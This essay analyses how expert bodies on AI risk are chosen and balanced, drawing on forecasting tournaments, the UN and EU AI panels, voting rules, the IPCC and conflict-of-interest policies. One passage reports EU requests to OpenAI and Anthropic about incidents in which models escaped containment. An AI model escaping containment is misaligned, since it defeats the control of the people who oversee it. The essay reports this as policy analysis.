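The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament illustrates how much depends on the entry test. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other subjects. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events over months or a few years. A founder would choose experts for their knowledge of the hazard, or superforecasters for their proven judgement.

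*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together.

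The experts were not a random sample of their field. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. Some of the difference between the two groups' estimates may therefore reflect which networks the organisers could reach.

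In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compared the forecasts with events. On the questions resolved by then, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists about 9%.

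This counts modestly in the specialists' favour. Someone can know how fast AI improves without knowing whether it will kill everyone, and participants' accuracy on the early questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of extinction risk. These track records therefore give a founder little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

Longer discussion doesn't seem to resolve disagreements about AI risk. In *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. After many hours of work, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. By the end, the participants understood each other's arguments quite well, but they disagreed about how the world works over long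 periods, and few events before 2030 would have changed their minds.

### One seat on a board of 21

Such differences can decide what a board does. Imagine a board of 21 members that must stop any AI training run with more than a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. By the formula for inductive risk, that threshold treats one disaster as being as bad as 99 needless stops. Each specialist on the board thinks that a proposed run has a 3% chance of catastrophe, and each forecaster thinks that it has a 0.4% chance. (These figures are close to the tournament's medians, but the tournament asked about the rest of the century and not about a single run.)

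If the board has 11 specialists and 10 forecasters, its median estimate is 3% and it stops the run. If a forecaster replaces one specialist, the median falls to 0.4% and the run goes ahead, even though the evidence and the other 20 members' opinions haven't changed.

How far the result depends on a single seat also depends on how the board combines its members' views.

| Rule | 11 specialists, 10 forecasters | 10 specialists, 11 forecasters | Specialists needed to stop the run |
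|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate, or majority vote | Stop | Allow | 11 |
| Average estimate | Stop (1.8%) | Stop (1.6%) | 5 |
| Two-thirds vote needed to allow a run | Stop | Stop | 8 |

Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority resembles the last row. It makes the board cautious, and changing one seat near the middle no longer changes the decision, though it still can when there are seven or eight specialists. Averaging the estimates makes the board even more cautious, because a few high estimates outweigh many low ones. A founder who cares about the outcome should therefore examine the voting rule as closely as the list of members.

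A small bias in the definition of an expert can influence a body's decisions almost as much as deliberately choosing its members. Suppose the appointing authority picks all 21 members at random from a large pool of people who meet the definition. If half the pool are specialists, they will have a majority half the time. If the definition raises their share of the pool to 60%, they will have a majority about 83% of the time, and at 70%, about 97% of the time.

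On a real board, replacing one person would usually move the median only slightly, because specialists disagree among themselves, as forecasters do, and some members would give estimates between 0.4% and 3%. Membership decides the outcome only when the threshold falls between the two groups' estimates. With a threshold of 5% or 0.1%, both groups would agree about what to do. A founder who sets the threshold before the board exists can't know whether it will fall between their estimates.

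### What 272 experts can show

A larger sample does not solve the problem if everyone in it met the same criteria. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

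The experts thought that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count as a catastrophe. Even with practical safeguards, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts for their survey in four ways. They invited people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to suggest colleagues, let people put themselves forward on a public form, and approached others through professional networks. They invited 826 people through the database and the suggestions, and 163 of them completed the survey. Every participant needed either two years in a relevant job, such as a post at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or three substantial pieces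 of research on AI governance and risk.

The researchers defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI. This definition suits a study of harms, but it is also an entry test of the kind that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. An engineer who had built AI systems for twenty years and thought the harms were minor would have had less reason to answer the invitation. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. They may have been the people who worried about it most.

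The method of answering may also have raised the figures. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People tend to give some points to every option in such tasks, which could help explain why even the mildest risks ended up with a 5% chance of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that their experts have no proven record as forecasters, that people who volunteer may be unusually concerned, and that 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. They describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe and not as measured frequencies. (They also cite a 3% risk of extinction as the view of the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, when it was the specialists' median. The superforecasters' figure was much lower.)

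The study is good evidence of what people who work on AI harms think after hearing one another's reasons, including whom they hold responsible, which was mostly governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. It is much weaker evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think, and weaker still of the true chance of a catastrophe. Even the experts' ranking of risks needs careful interpretation, because the five they rated most severe were only 0.05 apart on a five-point scale.

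A founder could still learn something about recruitment from this study if the researchers compared the estimates of the people they invited with those of the volunteers. Much higher estimates from the volunteers would suggest that an open call attracts worried people, which the organisers of the next UN panel would want to know.

### Whose topics the UN panel chose

As Tucker and colleagues complained, the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* emphasises catastrophic risk, which is what some of the panel's best-known members research.

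Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, extends the complaint to the report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel's definition instead describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and does not mention people. Salvaggio connects this with the work of Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, on AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect. If AI seems to act by itself, readers may forget to ask who built it and why.

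It is fair to criticise the definition, but its link to Bengio is weak. The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act left them out in 2024, so the change began well before the panel existed. The panel may have just followed these earlier definitions.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger argument, but it also applies to them. They work at a Swedish laboratory that studies AI's effects on people and institutions, and they wanted the panel to say more about the harms and inequalities existing AI systems cause. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Their preferred emphasis matches their research as closely as the panel's emphasis matches Bengio's. This doesn't make either side wrong, since researchers tend to study what they already think is important.

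For the same reason, counting pages would not settle the dispute. Even if each topic's share of the pages exactly matched the share of members who study it, the members might have favoured their own subjects, or the UN might have chosen people who work on the most important ones. A useful test needs to compare the members with people who could have been on the panel but were not.

The UN could use its unsuccessful applicants as a comparison group. Its officials could draw several groups of 40 at random from those who were qualified and ask each group to rank the same list of topics before seeing the panel's work. If most groups put catastrophic risk near the top, the panel's emphasis would look like the field's ordinary judgement. If the rankings varied widely with the groups' specialities, Tucker and colleagues would have good evidence that membership matters. The comparison would be imperfect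 because people who apply to sit on an AI panel may find AI more alarming, or more important, than their colleagues do.

Members could also record their own rankings, which would take an afternoon but would have to be done before they start drafting the full report due in 2027. Readers could then see whether the final version reflected the members' average view or had moved towards the co-chairs' priorities.

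The Delphi study is the nearest thing to a comparison so far. Its participants also put AI's dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks, so Bengio and the UN panel are not alone in that concern. But the same top five included false information and the concentration of power, which are closer to what Tucker and colleagues wanted to read about. The two groups also overlap, since Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN panel, is a listed author on the Delphi study.

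## Choosing a balanced membership from the nominations

An appointing authority with more qualified candidates than seats has to consider them as a group, because forty excellent specialists in the same subject would make a poor panel. Founders can balance a group by nationality, gender, discipline, employer, source of funding, or what members thought about the risk before they joined.

Rules on balance usually cover only nationality, gender and discipline. Officials can check nationality from a passport, and the governments that negotiate the rules care about it. Employers and funding are harder to classify, since a professor may also run a company and a charity's money may come from someone who made a fortune in technology. Prior views are harder still, because candidates can hide or change them and an official who asked about them would seem to be applying a political test.

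In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The Act doesn't specify how to measure balance, and in a 1989 case about a food safety committee, one appeals judge argued that the requirement gave courts no standard to apply.

No body of ordinary size has room for every combination of attributes. Five regions, two sexes and eight specialities make 80 combinations, and adding three kinds of employer and two views of the risk makes 480. A founder can only balance each attribute separately, for example by giving half the seats to women and a fifth to each region. The totals may then look balanced even if all the women are lawyers and all the men are engineers.

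### Sixty seats for Europe's AI panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets detailed rules for the European Union's scientific panel on AI. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission set the panel's maximum size at 60 members.

The nationality rules apply to 30 countries: the 27 EU members, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each should have between one and three nationals on the panel, as long as someone qualified applies and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60, which leaves at most 12 for people from elsewhere. If each of the 30 countries gets one seat, at least 18 of the remaining 30 must also go to their nationals.

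The European Commission has published the members' names and nationalities, which anyone can check against the rules.

| | Rule | Published list |
|---|---|---|
| Nationals of the 30 countries | At least 48 | 49 |
| Nationals of other countries | At most 12 | 11 |
| Countries with a member | All 30, if qualified people apply | 29 (none from Liechtenstein) |
| Members from any one of the 30 | At most 3 | 3 each from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden |

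The list meets all of these limits, assuming that Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, had no suitable applicant. Among the 11 others, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two members each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. Small countries have many seats for their population. Malta has one member and Germany three, so Malta has almost fifty times as many seats per resident.

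Members may work outside their country of nationality, as several members of the UN's panel do. ELLIS (2026), a network of AI researchers in Europe, announced that ten of its members had joined the EU panel and described each as "representing" a country, although they are appointed as individuals under the regulation. Alessandro Abate counts towards Italy's three but works at Oxford. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany has three researchers on the panel, who count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Germany's limit of three therefore applies to German citizens, not to everyone who works in Germany.

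The regulation doesn't limit the number of members from one employer. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence joined the panel. The five all have different nationalities, so the national limits had no effect on them as a group. The UN's limit of two per affiliation would have excluded one of the three who still work there. One of the five also belongs to ELLIS, so the research centre and the network together account for 14 of the 60 members, or nearly a quarter.

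### What the rules left open

The rules for balancing disciplines are much looser than those for balancing nationalities. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists eight areas of expertise, including model testing, cyberattacks, measuring computing power, and risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of the eight areas. The Commission had to seek a mixture of disciplines, but no area had a minimum number of seats.

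Most members are computer scientists. The others include the legal scholar Michèle Finck, the philosopher Judith Simon, the economist Jakub Growiec, and two doctors who work on biological threats, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. According to the Commission's web page, most members work in academia, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The page doesn't mention companies, partly because the regulation bars people who work for AI providers.

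The United Nations' short biographies of its 40 panel members show a different mixture of employers. About 27 members work mainly at universities or research institutes. Seven work mainly at companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and the other six work elsewhere, for example at a government research agency or a health charity. Only about five specialise in the humanities, law, the social sciences or journalism. According to the United Nations, 19 members are women and 21 are men. Reviewers could balance the sexes much more precisely than the disciplines because they could count women and men.

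Neither set of rules covers members' prior views of the risk. At least ten members of the EU panel have worked for organisations that specialise in the dangers of advanced AI or other catastrophic risks. They include Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, Adam Gleave of FAR AI, and Michael Chen and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. Two of these organisations are on Hastings-Woodhouse's list of places to recruit members for an AGI safety board. Ten is far from a majority, but nothing required the Commission to find an equally well-informed person who thinks the danger is small.

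Applicants also had to declare funding that they or their institutions had received in the past five years, but the rules don't limit how many members may depend on one source. The lack of a limit matters because the study of catastrophic risk is a small field, and one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has funded many of the organisations in it.

The EU tries to balance interests in a separate body, an Advisory Forum drawn from industry, academia and civil society, which it appointed on the same day as the panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The forum has 174 ordinary members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, and five permanent ones, including FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA, 2026). Members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones (Uuk,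 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The forum gives general advice, while the panel, which has no such balance of interests, can raise formal alerts.

### What 20 or 31 members can do

An alert about a dangerous model needs the support of a simple majority of all the panel's members, which is 31 of 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If ten members miss the vote, 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%, must support the alert. The panel's voting rules may include a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects, which could make absences matter less.

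The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from an AI company. The request comes from a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, and needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. So 20 worried members can request documents even if the other 40 see no danger, but they can't raise an alert by themselves. The lower threshold for requests makes sense because an unnecessary question does less harm than a false alarm. It also lets a minority act on its view, but only if enough people who hold that view are on the panel.

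Both powers are advisory. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and can close it without taking action. It can also refuse an information request that it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. If it grants the request, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task can see what the company supplies.

The panel has already influenced some of the AI Office's questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members suggested questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. The companies had to describe every case in which a model escaped containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result.

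A balanced panel may still produce unbalanced drafting teams. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the chair. Suppose half of the 60 members are worried about AI and half are relaxed about it. If the Commission picked three at random, all three would share an outlook about 24% of the time. A founder who wants balanced reports therefore has to consider who chooses the drafting teams as well as who chooses the panel.

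### The same people on several bodies

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, belongs to the EU panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government's notice about the report also describes him as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General on science generally. Maksym Andriushchenko, a member of the EU panel, led a chapter of the 2026 report, whose lead writers were Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026).

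Several others have moved between these bodies. Hoda Heidari, now on the UN panel, and Mantas Mazeika, now on the EU panel, helped write the safety report of January 2025. Its senior advisers included Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who joined the UN panel, and Fredrik Heintz, who joined the EU panel.

One explanation for the overlap in membership is that few people can assess a frontier model, explain the result to ministers and spare the time, so three committees looking for such people will find some of the same ones. Another is that the field has a closed circle, in which a seat on one body makes a person visible to the people filling the next. Both may be partly true, because experience on one panel is a real qualification for another, but only insiders can get that experience.

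A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate of how many candidates the panels could draw on. Ecologists mark and release one catch, then later take a second. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must contain many fish. Bengio is the only person on both the EU panel of 60 and the UN panel of 40. If both panels had been chosen at random from one pool of *N* people, the expected overlap would be 60 × 40 / *N*, so an overlap of one suggests a pool of about 2,400. With a pool of only 200, about 12 people would have been on both.

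This estimate is probably too high. The EU wanted mostly Europeans, while the UN sought members from around the world, and EU rules would have excluded the UN members who work for AI companies. These differences reduce the overlap regardless of the pool's size. A single shared member is also too little data for a precise estimate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same few dozen people fill every seat. In addition, none of the 39 members of Guterres's earlier advisory body on AI is on the UN panel that it recommended.

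It seems more plausible that expert bodies keep drawing on the same networks than on the same individuals. Schölkopf helped found both ELLIS and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which are well represented on the EU panel. Members who never serve together may have trained in the same groups and learned to take the same problems seriously.

The EU will have some evidence on whether a shortage of experts explains why some institutions have several seats, because its regulation requires a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not appointed. If that list is short, the Commission had little choice. If it contains hundreds of people from universities and networks with no seat, a shortage can't be the explanation.

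### How the climate panel chooses its authors

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had to choose a balanced group of authors since 1988. Governments and approved organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the member governments, selects the authors. The Bureau considers the expertise each chapter needs and the balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). A government can therefore nominate experts and help elect the Bureau, but it can't insist on its own candidate.

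Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks this process gives "strong assurances" of both inclusion and expertise, and wants the AI conference NeurIPS to learn from it. Studies of the authors the IPCC chose are less encouraging.

*Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) counted the panel's authors by country. About 45% of countries, nearly all of them developing countries, had never had an author. Countries were more likely to take part if they were richer or more populous, had more university graduates or spoke English. A country with few climate scientists has few people to nominate, so these findings don't prove that the Bureau was biased. But the poorest countries, which often suffer most from climate change, had little part in writing the panel's reports.

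In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) studied the careers of the authors who assessed ways to reduce emissions for the IPCC's fifth report. Many authors from outside the US and UK had trained at institutions in those two countries, and a small group wrote papers together regularly. Economists, engineers and natural scientists dominated, and almost no authors came from the humanities. The researchers concluded that choosing authors from more countries might widen the range of opinions less than people had assumed.

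The balance of nationality and gender, which Bureau members can see on a nomination form, has since improved. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC chose 664 authors and review editors from 111 countries in August 2025, out of about 3,800 nominees. About 51% are from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44% in the previous cycle, and 46% are women, up from 33%. These figures don't show whether the authors still share the same training and co-authors, so somebody would have to repeat Corbera's study to find out.

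### Whether variety improves judgement

Balancing a panel is fairer, and it may also lead to better answers. Cremer and Kemp gave the second reason, citing the theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page imagined people looking for the best solution to a problem. Each person has a fixed method for improving a solution and gets stuck when that method finds nothing better. The group passes the solution around until everyone is stuck.

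A small example shows how this can favour variety. Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and each attempt starts from one chosen at random. Ann's method turns solutions 1 and 2 into solution 3, but can't improve on 3. Ben's method only turns 3 into 4. Working alone, Ann averages 3.25 points and Ben 2.75, so Ann is the better problem-solver. Two people with Ann's method still average 3.25, because neither can improve on 3. Ann and Ben together always reach 4, because Ben can improve on 3 when Ann can't.

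Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that nobody's method ever makes a solution worse, that no individual always finds the best solution, and that someone in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best. It also assumes that the pool is very large and contains many people with each method, and that a single method has the highest average score. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the top individual performers, because the top performers all use the same method while the random group contains every method it needs.

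Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) argues that the result follows almost entirely from these assumptions, because a group that contains every useful method will obviously beat many copies of one method that sometimes fails. Thompson also found that the published theorem needed an extra assumption to be true. Hong and Page had supported it with computer simulations in which random groups of ten scored about 94.5 out of 100 and the ten best individuals scored about 92.6. Thompson attributed that advantage to the randomness of the methods, not to diversity in any ordinary sense.

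Later simulations support a more limited conclusion. In Hong and Page's version, neighbouring solutions had unrelated values, so skill at one problem was of little use for the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues gave problems more regular patterns, so skill carried over and the best performers often beat the random groups. A founder should therefore want more variety where past expertise is a poor guide, as it may be for AI systems unlike any before them, and more specialists for a familiar problem such as reactor cooling.

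The model's assumption that everyone can see when one solution is better than another also fits catastrophic risk badly. In the model, if Ben proposes 4, Ann accepts it at once. On a real panel, someone may have the right answer about AI takeover and fail to convince anybody, because no test can settle the matter in time.

When members average their numerical estimates, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, a measure of how widely they are spread. Suppose the true chance of some accident is 4%. Two members who estimate 2% and 3% average 2.5%, which is 1.5 points too low. Two who estimate 2% and 7% are less accurate individually, but their average of 4.5% is only half a point too high because their errors go in opposite directions. Members from thirty countries would not have this advantage if they had all learned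 the same wrong assumption.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners concentrated on influenza and on coping with the deaths it would cause, and gave too little attention to preventing the spread of a different virus. Ministers did not receive "a broad enough range of scientific opinion", and they did not challenge the advice they got. Advisers lacked the freedom to express different views, and "groupthink", a group's tendency to agree too readily, often weakened their advice. The inquiry also criticised planners for neglecting the social and economic effects of a pandemic.

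The inquiry recommended regular use of red teams (outsiders who challenge the assumptions behind a plan) and a permanent independent body to advise on preparing for emergencies. Its second report, in November 2025, also recommended a register of experts from all four nations of the UK willing to advise in many kinds of emergency. A register would help officials look beyond people they already know, which is difficult in the first week of a crisis.

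These findings are good evidence that the planners thought too narrowly, but weaker evidence that a more varied committee would have avoided the mistake. The inquiry could not observe how Britain would have planned with different advisers, and influenza was a reasonable worry after causing the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The effect of red teams is also uncertain. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001), people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more original thoughts than those who faced someone they knew was playing devil's advocate. If that holds for expert panels, appointing a member who really disagrees may do more good than asking a member who agrees to argue the other side.

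### The price of balance

Every attribute a founder tries to balance makes a body larger or restricts the choice of members. A group of 12 has 66 possible pairs, while a group of 60 has 1,770. If all 60 members spoke equally long in a six-hour meeting, each would get six minutes. Large panels therefore divide into small teams, and the members of each team may know only their own part of the argument.

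Selection also takes time. The European Commission published *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) on 16 June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026. The panel first met in person that November. The search for balance was only one cause of the delay, but almost a year is a long wait for a panel whose members serve two-year terms.

The loss of depth in expertise is harder to measure. Many leading specialists in the most advanced AI are American, British or Chinese, and the EU rules allow at most 12 people from all non-member countries combined. The Commission filled 11 of those places, so it may have wanted more outsiders than the rules allowed. But European governments may trust the panel's alerts more because their own citizens helped write them.

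A founder can reduce these drawbacks by dividing the work between two groups. A dozen specialists could write a draft in a few weeks and send it to a much larger and more varied group, whose members would publish their objections beside the final text. The specialists would still decide which topics to cover, so the founder should choose at least a few of them for their differing views on how serious the risk is.

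## Handling conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know most about a dangerous technology work for the companies that build it or depend on donors with a stake in its future. If the founder of an expert body bars them all, the body loses their knowledge, but admitting them all gives outsiders a reason to dismiss its conclusions. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers studies by a network of science academies, allegations of bias can undermine a report no matter how competent the panel that wrote it.

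### What conflicts do to decisions

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues for strict exclusion in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter it sent to the European Commission before the Commission set up its AI panel. ICCL quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who held that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." It also argues that AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly.

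Conflicts of interest also create a legal risk. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled a refusal to approve a drug for alcohol dependence because an expert who had advised the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had also worked on a rival product. The drug's maker did not have to prove that the expert was biased. An AI company could use the same argument to challenge a decision that relied on a panel with conflicts of interest.

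ICCL expected the Commission to find enough independent experts easily, since public money funds Europe's best academics. A study that its letter cites makes this doubtful. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) looked at computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from a large technology company. This supports ICCL's fear of industry influence, but it also suggests that banning anyone who has ever taken such money would exclude much of the field.

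The best evidence on how conflicts affect votes comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. About 28% of members disclosed a conflict, but only about 1% stood aside. Excluding the conflicted members would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority.

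Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15 years of votes by FDA drug advisory committees and found that the kind of financial tie mattered. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. Excluding everyone with any tie would therefore have removed some experienced people for little benefit.

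This may be less reassuring for AI. Rival drug makers have opposing interests in whether one drug gets approved. But AI developers might all gain if a panel decided that none of them needed a licence, so a member's ties to five of them would not cancel out.

### From disclosure to exclusion

Private disclosure is the mildest tool. Members tell an official or a committee about their jobs, grants and shares, and the public has to trust whoever reviews their disclosures. Members may be more candid than they would be in a public disclosure, especially about their families' finances.

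Public disclosure lets journalists and rival experts check the forms, but it doesn't remove the conflict and can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough. This was a laboratory game between strangers, and scientists with reputations to protect may behave better, but the result is still a good reason not to treat disclosure as a solution.

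With *recusal*, a conflicted member stays on the body but takes no part in particular decisions. A virologist who advises one vaccine maker can sit out the discussion of its vaccine and still help with everything else. Recusal works badly when a decision affects a whole industry, because too many members may have to leave. It can also interact with voting rules in ways founders may not intend. When the EU panel votes on an alert, standing aside has the same effect as voting no, so recusal changes nothing if the conflicted members would have voted no to support the company. Requiring a majority of only the members eligible to vote would fix this.

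A *waiting period* bars people from serving on a body for a fixed time after a conflicting tie ends. Any length is somewhat arbitrary, and how much expertise the body loses depends on how quickly knowledge in the field goes out of date. After a two-year wait, a former employee of a nuclear power company still understands its reactors, while a former employee of an AI company has never worked on its current models.

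The strictest tool is to exclude people with conflicts of interest from membership, though the body can still question them. ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not do without conflicted experts, they should join the advisory forum instead of the scientific panel. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small panel to check the confidential evidence behind safety claims in papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Similarly, industry researchers could advise this panel without a vote when it lacked some expertise, and the panel would record what they contributed.

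### The secret committee of 2009

In the spring of 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus spread from North America. Margaret Chan, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), consulted an emergency committee of outside experts and declared a pandemic on 11 June. The declaration was worth a lot of money to vaccine makers because it triggered contracts that several governments had already signed. WHO kept the names of nearly all the committee's members secret, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure.

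The virus was milder for most people than experts had feared. France had ordered 94 million vaccine doses but vaccinated only about six million people. Critics began to ask who had advised WHO and who was paying those advisers.

In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, that three scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had taken money from companies that made such products. The scientists had declared these ties elsewhere, but WHO had not published them with the guidance. WHO released the names of the emergency committee's members on 10 August 2010, the day it declared the pandemic over. Five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts, but WHO had thought none serious enough to exclude them. One of the five, Arnold Monto, had also helped write the 2004 guidance.

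A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial interests influencing, or trying to influence, WHO's decisions. Its members thought critics had overlooked the simpler explanation that public health officials want to prevent disease and save lives. But they criticised WHO for lacking a robust and open way of handling conflicts of interest. WHO was used to withholding experts' names until the end of a meeting, which might last a day. When it withheld them for many months, people began to suspect that it had something to hide.

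The finding that nobody had influenced WHO improperly is credible but limited. Documents and interviews can reveal pressure from a company, but not a bias that an adviser is unaware of. The reviewers also had a conflict of their own to explain, because they were examining the decisions of Chan, who had appointed them under WHO's rules. The evidence about secrecy is stronger. WHO could have published the five members' ties in April 2009 with little downside, and it published them anyway after a year of accusations.

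WHO now asks its experts to declare relevant interests from the past four years. For many committees, it publishes members' names and short biographies before they meet so that the public can comment. It names the members of emergency committees while those committees are still working. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, also require the Director-General to tell governments who is on an emergency committee.

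### Rules in force and a proposal

Other bodies have made quite different choices. The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised the lack of one. Tucker and colleagues describe its system as confidential disclosure with review by a standing committee. The test is whether a current interest could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. The policy doesn't bar whole industries, and one lead author of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming was a scientist at ExxonMobil.

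The European Medicines Agency is much stricter. It publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database and keeps current employees of drug companies off its committees. Most past interests restrict an expert for three years, but having led the development of a medicine can restrict them for longer. The agency can be this strict because it draws on thousands of experts from Europe's national drug regulators, while there is no comparable pool of experts on AI takeover or engineered pandemics.

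| Body | Who can see members' declarations | Current work for an affected company | Past ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Officials and a committee | Judged case by case | Mostly not covered |
| WHO | Officials; the public sees a summary | Judged case by case | Declared for four years |
| EMA | Anyone | Barred from committees | Usually restricted for three years |
| EU AI panel | Anyone | Barred if it could affect independence | Funding declared for five years; no waiting period |
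| UN AI panel | UN officials | Allowed | No stated limit |
| Proposed NeurIPS panel | Not specified | Advice only, no vote | Academics barred for 24 months after funding |

For its AI panel, the European Commission bars anyone who is an employee of an AI provider, or has a contract with one, "which could affect their independence". The independence condition is necessary because a "provider" in EU law can include a hospital that builds its own diagnostic software. But somebody then has to decide which contracts could affect a member's independence. The panel's secretariat identifies and manages conflicts, and the AI Office, which the panel advises, helps to run that secretariat. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

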